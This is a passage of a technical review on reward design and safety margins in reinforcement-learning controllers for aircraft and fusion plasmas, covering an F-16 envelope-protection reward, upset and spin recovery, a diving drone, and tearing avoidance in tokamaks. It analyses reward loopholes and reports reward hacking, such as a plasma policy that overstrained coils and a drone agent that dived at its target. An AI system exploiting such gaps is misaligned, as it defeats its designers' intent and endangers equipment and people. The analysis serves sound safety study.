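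The paper calls the tracking term a cost but writes it without a minus sign. With a positive weight, the term would reward the agent for ignoring the pilot, so either W_t is negative or the paper omitted a minus sign. The term also compares only magnitudes, so if the pilot asks for 10 degrees per second nose-up and the aircraft pitches down at 10, the tracking cost is zero. The tests show no such response, but this term would not discourage it.

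The warning threshold at 90% of the angle-of-attack limit is there, in the paper's words, "to prevent the agent from getting close to the limit". Before weighting, the penalty is very small:

| Value as a share of its limit | Angle-of-attack cost | Load-factor or pitch-rate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.012 | 0 |
| 110% | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| 120% | 0.111 | 0.040 |
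| 149% | 0.430 | 0.240 |

At the limit, the penalty is (0.1/0.9)², or about 0.012, an eighth of the survival reward. With W_a = 1 and perfect tracking, the agent would still earn a positive reward at 118% of the limit. The penalty could deter it much more strongly if W_a were 100, but the paper doesn't give a value for any of the four weights.

### How the weight sets the margin

The survival reward is the same at every angle, so it has no effect on the angle the agent prefers while the episode continues. That depends on how much tracking the agent gains from a larger angle. A simple model shows how sensitive the answer is to the weights. Suppose the steady pitch rate is proportional to the angle of attack, and that at the limit it reaches 80% of what the pilot asked for. Let x be the angle as a share of its limit and w the size of W_a relative to W_t. The agent then minimises

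(1 − 0.8x)² + w·((x − 0.9)/0.9)²,

which gives x = (0.648 + 0.9w)/(0.518 + w).

| Relative weight w | Angle the agent prefers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 119% of the limit |
| 1 | 102% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 100 | 90.2% |

With the same formula and the same 90% threshold, a controller can keep nearly the full reserve or fly beyond the limit, depending on the weights. Equal weights put the agent slightly over the limit. The preferred angle always stays above 90% of the limit because the penalty curve is flat where it begins. The first fraction of a degree past the threshold adds almost no penalty, so the agent goes past it whenever that improves tracking at all. The small aircraft's penalty, by contrast, is steepest at its 10-degree threshold.

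The model leaves out the load factor, which can become the stricter limit at high speed. When it does, the agent has even less incentive to keep a reserve, because the load-factor cost is zero up to the limit.

### What the terminal penalties leave open

The terminal penalties are large compared with these small penalties, but much unsafe flight does not trigger them. If the agent acted 100 times a second (the paper does not give the rate), the survival reward for a whole episode would be 100 points, and a single termination would subtract 400 or 600. The analysis below is based on the formula, and Çatak and colleagues report no agent that behaved as it describes.

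The clearest gap is that neither condition catches an aircraft that holds only one quantity beyond its limit, by less than 50%. For example, an aircraft at 149% of its angle-of-attack limit for the full 10 seconds triggers neither condition if its load factor and pitch rate stay within their limits. It loses points at every step, but if the weight on angle of attack is small, it could gain more from better tracking than it loses.

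A slow stall is one example of this gap. Suppose an aircraft reaches its angle-of-attack and load-factor limits together at some speed. At 70% of that speed, the dynamic pressure is about half, so an aircraft 40% over its angle limit would produce less than 70% of the allowed load factor even if the wing kept lifting normally, and a stalled wing would produce even less. The pitch rate can also be close to zero. Only the angle of attack is then over its limit, so the 2-second rule never applies, however long the stall lasts.

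Two quantities can also exceed their limits together for just under 2 seconds. If the timer restarts when one of them returns within its limit, an agent could repeat this indefinitely. Ending the episode after any single quantity spends, say, half a second beyond its limit would mostly close both gaps. But it might also end many early episodes before the agent learns to recover, so some leniency in training is reasonable.

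### The test flights

Çatak and colleagues compared the learned controller with their classical one on three sets of pilot commands. In the first, the pilot asks for 25 degrees per second nose-up, the largest command used in training. At Mach 0.6, or about 203 m/s at that height, curving the flight path upwards at that rate requires a load factor of about 10 g. If the path curves more slowly than the nose rises, the angle of attack increases. A controller that keeps both load factor and angle of attack down therefore has to deliver less than the commanded pitch rate.

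Both controllers kept the aircraft inside its envelope. The classical controller followed the command better at first, but the learned one did better for the rest of the run. The paper describes the learned controller as using the angle-of-attack limit "more aggressively", despite the penalty meant to keep it away from that limit. It also describes the comparison of performance in this scenario as debatable.

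In the second scenario, the pilot asks for 10 degrees per second nose-down. Both controllers again protected the envelope, but the learned one tracked the command slightly better and, in the authors' view, made better use of the limits. The third scenario adds a roll of 60 degrees per second while the pitch command switches from up to down. The classical controller failed to protect the envelope during the switch. The learned one succeeded, which is a good result because it was trained only on constant pitch commands with no roll. However, the authors also designed the baseline, and a better-tuned classical controller might have succeeded too.

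They then ran the learned controller 71 times, with pitch commands from −10 to 25 degrees per second in steps of 0.5. The lowest command briefly took the aircraft past its negative limit. They accepted this because they defined failure as exceeding a limit for at least 2 seconds. The second scenario uses the same command, and they count the envelope as protected there.

The evaluation has the same 2-second allowance as the reward, so an agent that exploited it would still pass. Two seconds is also a long time for a fighter, whose nose moves through 50 degrees in that time at the highest command. Separately counting every time the aircraft exceeds a limit, and recording by how much and for how long, would show whether the controller depends on the allowance.

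When the researchers repeated the sweep with a roll command added, the angle of attack, load factor and pitch rate oscillated, and two runs failed. They attribute this to training without roll commands, which left the policy responding only weakly to roll rate and bank angle. They still judge the protection satisfactory.

### More of the envelope, or a reserve

The authors have a serious argument for flying close to the limits. A fighter that stops well short of what it can do is less agile, and pilots want to manoeuvre without watching every boundary. Four of the five take this argument further in *Loss of Control Prevention of an Agile Aircraft* (Altunkaya, Çatak and colleagues, 2024), where they limit only the pilot's commands and let the aircraft go beyond the usual fixed limits on its state. They report a much larger volume of stable manoeuvres than conventional limiters allow.

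An aircraft inside its flight envelope can still lose control, so the method checks how much turning force the control surfaces can add in the next instant. The F-16's horizontal tail moves at up to 60 degrees per second and stops at 25 degrees. In a hundredth of a second it can normally move 0.6 degrees, but at 24.8 degrees it can move only 0.2 degrees further before it reaches the stop. A fixed angle-of-attack limit does not account for this, so it may be too cautious in one manoeuvre and too permissive in another.

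Flight tests on a real aircraft support keeping a reserve below the limit. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report flights from September 2024 on a modified F-16 with a safety filter that corrected the pilot's commands. In one test, they set a limit of 4 g and told the pilot to pull hard on the stick. The filter never commanded more than 4 g, and in the filter's simple model the load factor could not overshoot the command, but the measured load factor still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the model and the real response, and suggest either a more complex model or an added margin below the limit.

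The overshoot was small and apparently harmless, but it occurred in the load factor, for which Çatak and colleagues' reward includes no reserve. Their simulator models the aircraft's motion in more detail than the filter did, but it also uses a simple first-order lag for each control surface. A policy that learns to fly right at the limit in this simulator could plausibly overshoot in the same way on a real F-16.

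A reserve can also be too large. Singletary and colleagues found that their filter began to intervene rather far above the altitude floor, and they want it to be less conservative there. A sensible reserve would match the model's error in each quantity. The fixed 10% in the angle-of-attack term has no stated connection to any such error, and how much of it remains after training depends on the unknown weight.

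So it is hard to call the learned controller's behaviour reward hacking, because its designers looked at the result and liked it. If they had wanted the aircraft to stay below 90% of the limit, the same flights would count as a failure, but the pass criterion for the three scenarios would not have detected it.

### Later work

*Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* has had little follow-up, with only two citations listed in its publication record. Antonakis and Kraïem say that work on learned envelope protection is still rare and that the lack of theoretical safety guarantees currently blocks its use in industry.

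Some newer work gets its guarantees by moving the limit out of the reward. *Aircraft Stability and Safety* (2026), from an overlapping group, protects the angle of attack, load factor and rotation rates with control barrier functions, mathematical conditions that restrict the controller's actions so that the aircraft cannot leave the safe region, provided the model is right. An earlier version dates from 2024, so this was a parallel effort and probably not a reaction to the learned controller's results. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) keeps the learning but restricts the agent to actions that its model classes as safe. The future work it lists includes uncertainty, which is where the F-16 controller had trouble with the 4 g limit.

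Antonakis and Kraïem limit the uncertainty of the controller's predictions instead of specifying a maximum angle of attack. They train a neural network on recorded simulator flights to predict the aircraft's motion, and they estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The controller looks 4 seconds ahead and incurs a penalty when the uncertainty exceeds ten times its typical level in the training data. In three simulated sequences with violent pilot inputs, the controller kept the angle of attack below 15 degrees, while the unprotected aircraft reached as much as 50.

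This method puts the penalty where the model is least reliable, which improves on a fixed percentage. But flight can be dangerous even where the model is reliable. If the recordings included enough stalled flight for the network to predict it well, the penalty for stalling would shrink, though a stall would be just as dangerous. The method would also need a separate limit for loads that the network can predict accurately but the pilot cannot withstand.

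## Upset recovery and ground-target tracking: behaviour that changed with the reward

The F-16 study reports a single reward and the controller it produced. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (Demir, Cilan and colleagues, 2026) also describes the versions that went wrong, which makes the effect of a reward term easier to see. The researchers tried four rewards for a military jet trainer. They added a limit on load factor in the last one because the agent's earlier recoveries kept exposing the pilot to negative g.

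### A recovery system for a jet trainer

An upset is an unintended departure from normal flight. The usual thresholds are a nose more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, or a bank of more than 45 degrees. Some military aircraft have a pilot-activated recovery system, which returns the aircraft to level flight. Engineers have traditionally designed these systems by hand. One early design divided the possible attitudes into seven sectors and used a separate manoeuvre for each.

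Demir and colleagues at Turkish Aerospace trained their agent in the company's flight model of its Hürjet trainer. The agent controls only the elevator and the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, because the company's experts thought a recovery should be possible without the throttle or rudder. Training episodes started from the whole range of possible upsets.

### Four versions of the reward

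The basic reward depends on two angles, both of which are zero in level flight. One is the bank angle φ. The other is the flight path angle θ, between the aircraft's direction of travel and the horizontal. With the weights in the paper's final table, the reward per step is

r = 0.75/(1 + |θ|/4.5°) + 0.25/(1 + |φ|/9°).

The paper lists the two scale factors as 4.5 and 0.157 without units. They are most plausibly in degrees for the flight path and radians for the bank (0.157 radians is 9 degrees). Level flight earns one point per step. The reward rises steeply close to level flight and is almost flat far from it.

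Agents trained on these two terms alone made oscillating commands, much like the small aircraft's rudder commands. Demir and colleagues therefore subtracted points for fast movement of either control. A larger penalty gave smoother commands, but when it was too large the agent did nothing, probably because small corrections earn so little reward. In a 45-degree climb, lowering the flight path by one degree raises the reward by only about 0.0014 points per step. The discount factor is 0.9, so keeping that gain on every later step is worth about 0.014 points in total. With the final weights, one step of elevator movement at full speed loses 0.1 points, so it raises the total reward only if it leads to an improvement of several degrees.

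They then tried to make the agent correct the two angles in sequence by multiplying the reward for one angle by the reward for the other. Levelling the wings, for example, earned little until the flight path was nearly level. Neither order produced an acceptable policy. The agents could not correct the flight path without also levelling the wings.

In the final change, Demir and colleagues ended the episode whenever the load factor fell below −2 g, which they write can be lethal. This limit protects the pilot and is stricter than the airframe requires. Turkish Aerospace's product page for the *HÜRJET* lists limits of +8 g and −3 g for the aircraft.

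### Why the agent turned upside down

After this change, the agent recovered from a nose-high upset by keeping the bank angle between 90 and 270 degrees while it brought the flight path down, and then rolling level. The earlier agent had corrected the bank and flight path angles at the same time and gone into negative g.

The geometry explains the difference. The flight path angle changes at a rate of

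(g/V)·(n·cos φ − cos θ),

where V is the speed, n is the load factor and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a steep climb this rate has to be negative. With the wings level, cos φ is 1, so gravity can bend the path down slowly, but anything faster requires a negative n. Between 90 and 270 degrees of bank, cos φ is negative. The wing's lift then points below the horizon, and positive g pulls the path down. The table shows the rates in a 45-degree climb at 150 m/s, a speed chosen for illustration.

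| Bank angle | Load factor | Change in flight path per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (upright) | +1 g | 1.1° up |
| 0° | 0 g | 2.6° down |
| 0° | −2 g | 10.1° down |
| 90° | any | 2.6° down |
| 180° (inverted) | +2 g | 10.1° down |
| 180° | +4 g | 17.6° down |

An inverted aircraft at +2 g brings its path down as fast as an upright one at −2 g. The inverted aircraft can also pull harder to bring its path down faster, because it has several g left before the airframe's positive limit, while the upright aircraft has already reached the cutoff. In a steep climb, then, the faster recovery also stays away from the limit. With the turning aircraft and the F-16, by contrast, better performance took the system towards its limit.

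Demir and colleagues compared the final agent with a classical recovery controller from two starting points:

| Start | Controller | Wings level after | Flight path level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° climb, 100° bank | Learned | about 6 s | about 8 s |
| 45° climb, 100° bank | Classical | about 8 s | not fully recovered |
| 60° climb, 30° bank | Learned | about 8 s | about 10 s |
| 60° climb, 30° bank | Classical | about 12 s | not fully recovered |

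The run from 30 degrees of bank is more striking, because the agent had to roll away from level flight first. An aircraft at 100 degrees is already slightly closer to inverted than to upright, so rolling further over is the shorter way.

In both runs, the wings came level about two seconds before the flight path did. The agent probably starts to roll upright as the path nears the horizon, then corrects the last few degrees while upright. It can do this without negative g because gravity alone lowers a nearly level path by almost 4 degrees per second at 150 m/s.

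Demir and colleagues plot the load factor but do not state its lowest value, so the paper does not show exactly how close the agent came to −2 g. They call the exposure to negative g "minimal" when they introduce the cutoff, and say they observed none when they compare the agent with the classical controller. They also write that the negative-g situation "still exists" in the run from 60 degrees, but this could refer to either controller. These descriptions suggest that the agent kept most of its margin above −2 g.

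### An exploit or a sound manoeuvre

Flying instructors teach pilots to recover a trainer by rolling it upside down, though the manoeuvre may look like a trick to avoid the cutoff. The US Air Force's training command, AETC (2016), tells pilots of the T-6 propeller trainer to roll towards the nearest horizon from a nose-high attitude and pull back on the stick once past 90 degrees of bank. The aircraft may end up fully inverted, and the pilot rolls upright as the nose approaches the horizon. AETC forbids pushing the nose down instead, which could delay the recovery and bring the aircraft close to zero g, where the engine's oil pressure drops too low.

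The U.S. Navy's *Unusual Attitudes/Recoveries* (2000), a training text for the T-45 jet, is a closer match by type of aircraft. At 150 knots or more, the pilot rolls inverted, uses positive g to bring the nose to the horizon, keeps the g positive and then rolls upright. The agent's nose-low recoveries barely changed when the cutoff was introduced, because an aircraft in a dive has to bend its path upwards, and an upright aircraft does that with positive g.

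The manoeuvre is sound. The agent from before the cutoff was added is a better candidate for reward hacking, because it scored well on the two angles while subjecting the pilot to forces that the reward left out.

Demir and colleagues also report that "domain experts" preferred the agent to the classical controller, mainly because the agent recovered faster. This is weaker evidence than the training manuals. The experts were employees of the company, and Demir and colleagues do not say how many there were or whether any were pilots, nor do they give separate pilot ratings. The classical controller was also a weak baseline in the two published runs, because it never fully levelled the flight path in either.

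### Shallow climbs and hard pulls

The cutoff has no effect until the load factor falls below −2 g, so the agent keeps a margin only if another manoeuvre earns more reward, which is true in a steep climb but probably not in a shallow one. If an aircraft is climbing at 10 degrees with its wings level, again at 150 m/s, pushing to −1.9 g would level its path in about a second. Rolling inverted and back would take longer and forfeit the reward for level wings in the meantime. The basic reward therefore favours the push, which leaves a margin of only 0.1 g. Demir and colleagues evaluated the agent across the whole range of upsets, but both published runs start in climbs of 45 degrees or more, where the agent has the least incentive to push close to the limit.

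The reward has a second gap, on the positive side. None of the listed terms penalises high positive g or a high angle of attack, and a harder pull brings the path level sooner. In the pilots' procedures, the U.S. Navy text sets a maximum angle of attack for the inverted pull, and AETC warns against pulling so hard that the wing stalls. Nothing in the published times suggests that the agent pulled too hard. It took about 8 seconds to correct 45 degrees, an average of less than 6 degrees per second, and in the table above even +2 g is enough for 10 degrees per second. If an agent learned to recover faster, its peak load factor and angle of attack would be worth checking.

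The reward also omits airspeed. AETC tells pilots who are flying slowly to wait until the nose is definitely below the horizon before rolling upright, so that the aircraft can regain speed. The agent earns its full reward for a level flight path at any speed, and it cannot add power.

### The cutoff and the order of recovery

Demir and colleagues credit the cutoff with the new manoeuvre, but their account of the final reward is inconsistent. The description of the cutoff has the reward for bank depending on the flight path, as in the sequential version. The results section rejects the sequential version and says that the best reward combines the two basic angles, the penalties on control movement and the g limit. The difference matters because the two forms reward very different behaviour during a climb:

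| State | Angles scored separately | Bank reward multiplied by path reward |
|---|---|---|
| 45° climb, inverted | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 45° climb, wings level | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Level path, inverted | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Level path, wings level | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the angles are scored separately, rolling upright in mid-climb immediately quadruples the reward, and a fast correction from that attitude needs negative g. This fits the earlier agent's behaviour. If the bank reward depends on the flight path, rolling upright early gains almost nothing, and the reward encourages the order that the final agent followed.

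The results section's version seems more likely. The sequential reward had already failed to train an acceptable policy, and adding a way to fail seems unlikely to have fixed that. In that case the cutoff overcame a strong incentive to level the wings first. Comparing both forms with and without the cutoff would settle the question, but the paper does not do this.

Timing may be one reason a bare cutoff worked here but failed to keep the small interception aircraft from stalling. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its value, so this agent learns mostly from what happens soon after each action. The load factor responds quickly to the elevator, so the episode ends soon after the push that caused it to end. The agent also had a good alternative to learn, since the inverted recovery earns more than a push that ends the episode.

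### Chattering controls in a spin recovery

Demir and colleagues found that their first agent oscillated, so they added a penalty for oscillation. Sayyed, Konar and Sinha (2026) left out that penalty and published the result in *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario*. Their agent recovers a simulated F-18 research aircraft from a flat spin, in which the stalled aircraft rotates like a disc and falls rapidly. The test starts at an angle of attack of about 71 degrees, with the nose swinging round at 84 degrees per second.

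The reward has two phases. While the aircraft rotates faster than about 10 degrees per second, the agent loses points for rotation about each axis and for combinations of rotations. Below that rate, it loses points for any difference from a target angle of attack of about 17 degrees, and gains bonuses for holding the angle of attack, sideslip and bank within a degree of their targets. Leaving the flight envelope or straying far from the targets ends the episode and subtracts 1,000 points. This penalty is large enough to remove any incentive to end the episode early, because staying in the initial spin loses about 3 points per step, which adds up to only about 300 with a discount factor of 0.99.

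The agent stopped the spin and levelled off after losing about 4,000 feet, but the aircraft's control surfaces chattered. Sayyed and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a penalty on how fast the controls move. The reward does penalise the square of each action, but squaring removes the sign, so a rudder held at 5 degrees incurs the same penalty as one that flips between +5 and −5 degrees at every step. The agent acts 100 times a second, and the simulator limits how far a surface can move but not how fast, so it allows movements that a real surface could not follow.

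They propose a penalty on the change between successive actions and expect it to remove the chatter, but they did not test it. Demir and colleagues' experience suggests that the penalty would help and that its weight would have to be chosen carefully. The chatter came from a term missing from the reward, not from operating near a limit on the aircraft's state, and the recovery looked successful on every quantity the reward did cover.

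### Diving at a ground target

*Addressing Undesirable Emergent Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning UAS Ground Target Tracking*, by Lehman, Hackett and Valasek, describes an agent that flew a simulated drone with a fixed camera and earned more reward the closer a ground target was to the centre of the image. The agent learned to dive at the target, while the usual training curves for reward and episode length looked stable. This behaviour did not involve holding a quantity just inside a limit either. A different aircraft model helped somewhat, but the agent still spiralled down. A penalty for flying below a set altitude greatly reduced the dives, but many episodes still began with a dive that stopped short of the ground, and episodes lasted only about 400 steps whichever learning algorithm the researchers used. Further changes to the reward roughly doubled that length. A conventional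 flight controller between the agent and the control surfaces raised it from about 400 to 1,350 steps. Episodes became about 49 times as long on average, and the drone stopped hitting the ground, when the agent commanded only the bank angle and did so twice a second instead of 100 times. The slower commands helped because a turn takes several seconds to bring any benefit, so at 100 commands a second the agent had to keep choosing to turn for hundreds of steps first.

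## Fusion plasma held below a predicted instability

In most of the flight tasks, a controller could stay well away from its limit. A fusion reactor has less room to do this, because a plasma far below its stability limit is also at low pressure and produces little power. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to raise the pressure while keeping a predicted instability score below a chosen threshold. They tested it on DIII-D, a magnetic fusion machine in San Diego. A neural network predicts the score, so the safety margin depends on how accurate that network is.

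### Pressure and tearing in a tokamak

DIII-D is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vacuum chamber surrounded by magnetic coils. The coils confine a hydrogen plasma that is hotter than the core of the Sun, according to DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control*. Higher pressure means more fusion reactions. Physicists usually quote the normalised pressure β_N, which scales the plasma's pressure by the magnetic field and the plasma's current and size.

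The magnetic field lines wind around the doughnut-shaped plasma on nested surfaces. The safety factor q is the number of times a line goes around the long way for each time it goes around the short way. Where q is a whole number or a simple fraction, the lines close on themselves, and the surfaces can tear and reconnect into separate loops called magnetic islands. If the islands grow, the plasma has a tearing instability and loses energy that the operators cannot recover. Often it then disrupts, meaning that confinement collapses and the discharge ends. Seo and colleagues call tearing the leading cause of disruptions and warn that even a few could irreversibly damage ITER, the large international tokamak under construction.

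ITER's baseline plan makes the problem harder because it combines a q of about 3 near the plasma's edge with slow rotation. The low q puts the q = 2 surface close to the wall, and an island in a slowly rotating plasma easily locks to the wall. But a low q also increases the fusion gain, which is proportional to β_N divided by the square of the edge q. Lowering the edge q from 4 to 3 at the same β_N raises the gain by 78%.

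Computing tearing stability from the physics takes far too long for real-time control, so Seo and colleagues trained a neural network on past DIII-D experiments. They labelled each phase of those experiments as stable or tearing, based on a magnetic sensor signal. The network takes the plasma's profiles (how temperature, density and other quantities vary from the core to the edge) and the planned control settings. It outputs the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds later as a number between 0 and 1, which they call the tearability.

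### A reward with a cliff at the threshold

The policy observes five profiles and sets two things, the total power of the heating beams and the triangularity of the plasma, which is how strongly its cross-section is D-shaped. With T for the tearability and k for the threshold, the reward is

R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise.

Both β_N and T are the network's predictions for 25 milliseconds after the action. The table gives the reward at β_N = 2 for the three thresholds that Seo and colleagues tried.

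| Predicted tearability | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The agent receives no reward for pressure above the threshold k. Unlike the F-16 agent, it cannot exceed the limit in exchange for better performance, because any state below k earns more than any state above it. The penalty also has the same slope everywhere, unlike the small aircraft's, so a small reduction improves the reward as much at 0.9 as at 0.55.

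Below the threshold, the tearability has no effect on the reward. At the same pressure, a plasma at 0.49 gets the same reward as one at 0.1, but pressure is usually higher at 0.49. So the agent should go right up to k, as it did in the set-point example when the simulator had no scatter. Here the designers intended this and put the whole reserve into the choice of k.

At each training iteration, Seo and colleagues drew a set of profiles at random from the experimental data, let the agent choose its settings, and computed the reward from the network's prediction. As they describe it, no simulated disruption ever ends an episode, so the agent learns about disruptions only through the reward.

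### Three thresholds on DIII-D

| Discharge | Controller | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, target β_N = 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, target β_N = 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Learned, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 193280 | Learned, k = 0.5 | No disruptive instability before the planned end |
| 193281 | Learned, k = 0.7 | No disruptive instability before the planned end |

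With k = 0.5, the estimated tearability stayed just below the threshold until the end, and the discharge delivered more pressure over its whole length than the stable conventional one. With k = 0.7, the policy pushed the pressure harder early in the discharge. The tearability then rose to about 0.7 at 3.5 seconds and did not come down, though the plasma survived.

The most cautious setting, k = 0.2, was the one that failed. The policy held the tearability below 0.2 until 5 seconds, mostly by cutting the beam power. The network predicted the instability about 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy called for less power, but the power was already at its lower bound. The operators had set that bound because too little heating can make the plasma fall out of H-mode, its state of good confinement, but they had not included the bound in the training.

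A larger margin against one limit took the machine to another limit that the policy did not account for. Training on single 25-millisecond steps may have contributed, because an agent trained that way cannot learn to save some of its control range for later. Lower pressure isn't always safer either, since in some plasma states the network predicts that more beam power reduces tearability.

These results come from one discharge per threshold. Seo and colleagues argue that a discharge under active control provides more evidence than a conventional one with fixed settings because it contains many control cycles. That argument is fair for testing whether the policy tracks the threshold, but each discharge is still only one outcome for testing which threshold prevents disruptions. The ranking of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 could change with a few more runs or a different bound on beam power.

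In a sixth discharge, 193282, they added steady radio-frequency heating in the background. The machine lost control of the plasma current at 3.1 seconds, for reasons unrelated to the policy. The tearability jumped above the threshold, and the policy quickly brought it back down. The plasma eventually disrupted anyway because the current was too low.

### What the predictor can and cannot guarantee

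A threshold of 0.5 can't mean accepting a 50% chance of tearing every 25 milliseconds. After 3.5 seconds, the k = 0.7 discharge stayed at a score of about 0.7 for the rest of its run. If each 25-millisecond window carried an independent 70% risk, the chance of surviving one second, or 40 windows, would be about 1 in 10²¹. At an independent 10% risk, it would still be only 1.5%. Risks in neighbouring windows are surely correlated, which weakens the argument, but the score looks much more like a ranking of states by danger than a measured probability. A designer therefore can't choose k from an acceptable disruption rate and has to find it by experiment.

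Measurement errors also make it uncertain whether a plasma is below the threshold. When Seo and colleagues changed the measured electron temperature in discharge 193280 by 10% in either direction, the predicted tearability changed by about 10% on average. The same change in electron density changed it by about 20%. If these are relative errors, a plasma that reads 0.49 could be at 0.59, so the policy's small margin below the threshold offers very little protection. The trend over time persisted despite these errors. That trend is what matters most for raising an alarm, but it matters less for a policy that holds tearability just under a fixed value.

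The reserve is also short in time. A tearability below 0.2 is a prediction for only the next 25 milliseconds, and in the k = 0.2 discharge a large instability followed within about half a second. In the conventional discharge that disrupted, the network could have given 200 milliseconds' warning. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the beams and coils can respond and whether they have any range left.

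Seo and colleagues tested the policy on 1,000 plasma states from the database, scoring its responses with the same network that had supplied its reward in training. The policy lowered the tearability in 98.6% of the unstable states and raised β_N in 90.7% of the stable ones. But if the network is wrong about some state, it would score the same wrong action highly in both training and the test. Optimisation tends to lead the policy to such states, as it does with any flawed simulator. The independent evidence is that two plasmas reached their planned end without a disruptive instability. Seo and colleagues also checked that the controlled discharges lay within the range of the network's training data, which makes a gross error less likely.

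### Keeping a policy away from what the simulator gets wrong

Two years earlier, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center had instead used a simulator built from physics, whose weaknesses were known. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies to control all 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, and ran them on the machine without further tuning. The policies accurately held the plasma's current, position and shape in a range of configurations, including one with two separate plasmas in the vessel.

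The simulator was generally accurate, but the researchers knew it represented the dynamics poorly in some regions. They used the reward to discourage the policy from entering those regions or ended the episode when it did, and called the technique "learned-region avoidance". They also ended episodes to enforce operating limits, such as the maximum coil current. A policy could earn at most 100 points for a second of control, and every termination carried a large negative reward. The 25-degree cutoff on the small aircraft had no such penalty.

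The best example from Degrave and colleagues is an electrical fault. When the current in a coil changes direction and the policy requests too little voltage, TCV's power supply can get stuck and deliver zero current for some time. The simulator's simplified power supply, with its fixed delay and voltage offsets, did not reproduce this. Instead of modeling the fault, they added a reward term that penalized currents near zero. The policy learned to apply more voltage as the current crossed zero, which prevented the fault on the real machine.

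The small aircraft's penalty above 10 degrees worked in much the same way. The method is easy to apply because the designer needs to know only where the model fails, not what happens there. It offers no protection where the model fails but nobody has noticed. To handle ordinary uncertainty, Degrave and colleagues used domain randomisation, varying the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile without telling the policy the values. They do not guarantee against disruptions, and recommend a separate protection layer for any tokamak that cannot tolerate one.

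Martin Riedmiller, a leader of the project, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that an early policy stabilised the plasma with coils meant for another purpose. The physicists were surprised that this worked, but it put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. They asked the team not to use the strategy again, for fear that it would eventually break something. The team removed the coils from the policy's control and successfully retrained the policy. This is a clear case of reward hacking, because the early policy's written objectives and limits did not cover the strain on the machine.

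### Plasma control since 2025

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer controller that responds to the risk of tearing in steps instead of at a single threshold. It uses the predicted probability of tearing over a time horizon the operator chooses. When the probability rises above 10%, the controller redirects one gyrotron, a microwave source that drives current in the plasma, from its normal job to the q = 2 surface, where it can suppress the tearing. Above 20%, it redirects a second, and so on. It smooths the probability first so that one bad reading doesn't move the hardware. A moderate error in the predictor then diverts one gyrotron too early or too late, which seems easier to tolerate than an error at a threshold where the whole reward changes sign. However, the rule is hand-written and doesn't try to maximise pressure.

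The same framework clamps every command to a fixed range before sending it, including commands from a learned policy that regulates β_N. The clamps protect the hardware, but the k = 0.2 discharge shows the risk of training a policy without the bounds that apply on the machine. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge a related risk. Their controllers send no command when an essential measurement fails, which can sometimes be more dangerous than sending a bad one.

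It isn't always clear whether a plasma has torn. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) finds no tearing in DIII-D discharge 199607, based on magnetic signals and β_N, but calls the discharge tricky to judge. *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) applies a pattern detector to microwave emission from the plasma's electrons and flags renewed tearing activity at 3.4 seconds in the same discharge. The activity may have been too weak to show in the magnetic signals, or the detector may have raised a false alarm. A predictor learns the definition of tearing used in its labels, and the labels used for Seo and colleagues' tearability came from a magnetic sensor.

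The best time horizon for predicting disruptions is also unsettled. Some predictors estimate the whole distribution of the time left before a disruption, while others estimate only whether one will come within a fixed period. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) compares several kinds on data from three tokamaks because researchers had not established which predicted risk makes the best disruption alarm.

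Other groups train against more than one learned model. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026), experiments are expensive and machine time is short, so controllers have to learn from past data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) uses an ensemble of 25 models of the plasma and picks a new one for each simulated trajectory. The reward doesn't explicitly penalize uncertainty, but outcomes vary more where the models' predictions differ, which should have some of the same effect as scatter in the set-point example. The paper assumes that the real tokamak's behavior falls within the range of the 25 models. An error shared by all of them would not make outcomes vary more, so it would not make the controller more cautious.

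A reward function can also reward margin directly. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained a policy in simulation to bring a plasma in the Chinese tokamak EAST from a small early state to full current. One part of their reward depends on how far each coil is from its maximum current. They combine the parts with a smooth minimum, which gives the most weight to the lowest score. If two parts score 0.9 and a third scores 0.3, a plain average gives 0.70 but their formula gives about 0.35, so the policy gains little by using up its coil margin to track the plasma's shape better. In the three test runs they describe in detail, the largest coil current was between 10.4 and 11.1 kiloamperes against a rating of 12.5, leaving 11 to 17% unused. Across 1,024 test scenarios, 58% of the plasmas reached the end of the run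 in the intended configuration. The failures were concentrated at high current density, where the researchers suspect the targets are unreachable.

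## A cost budget that the best policy spends in full

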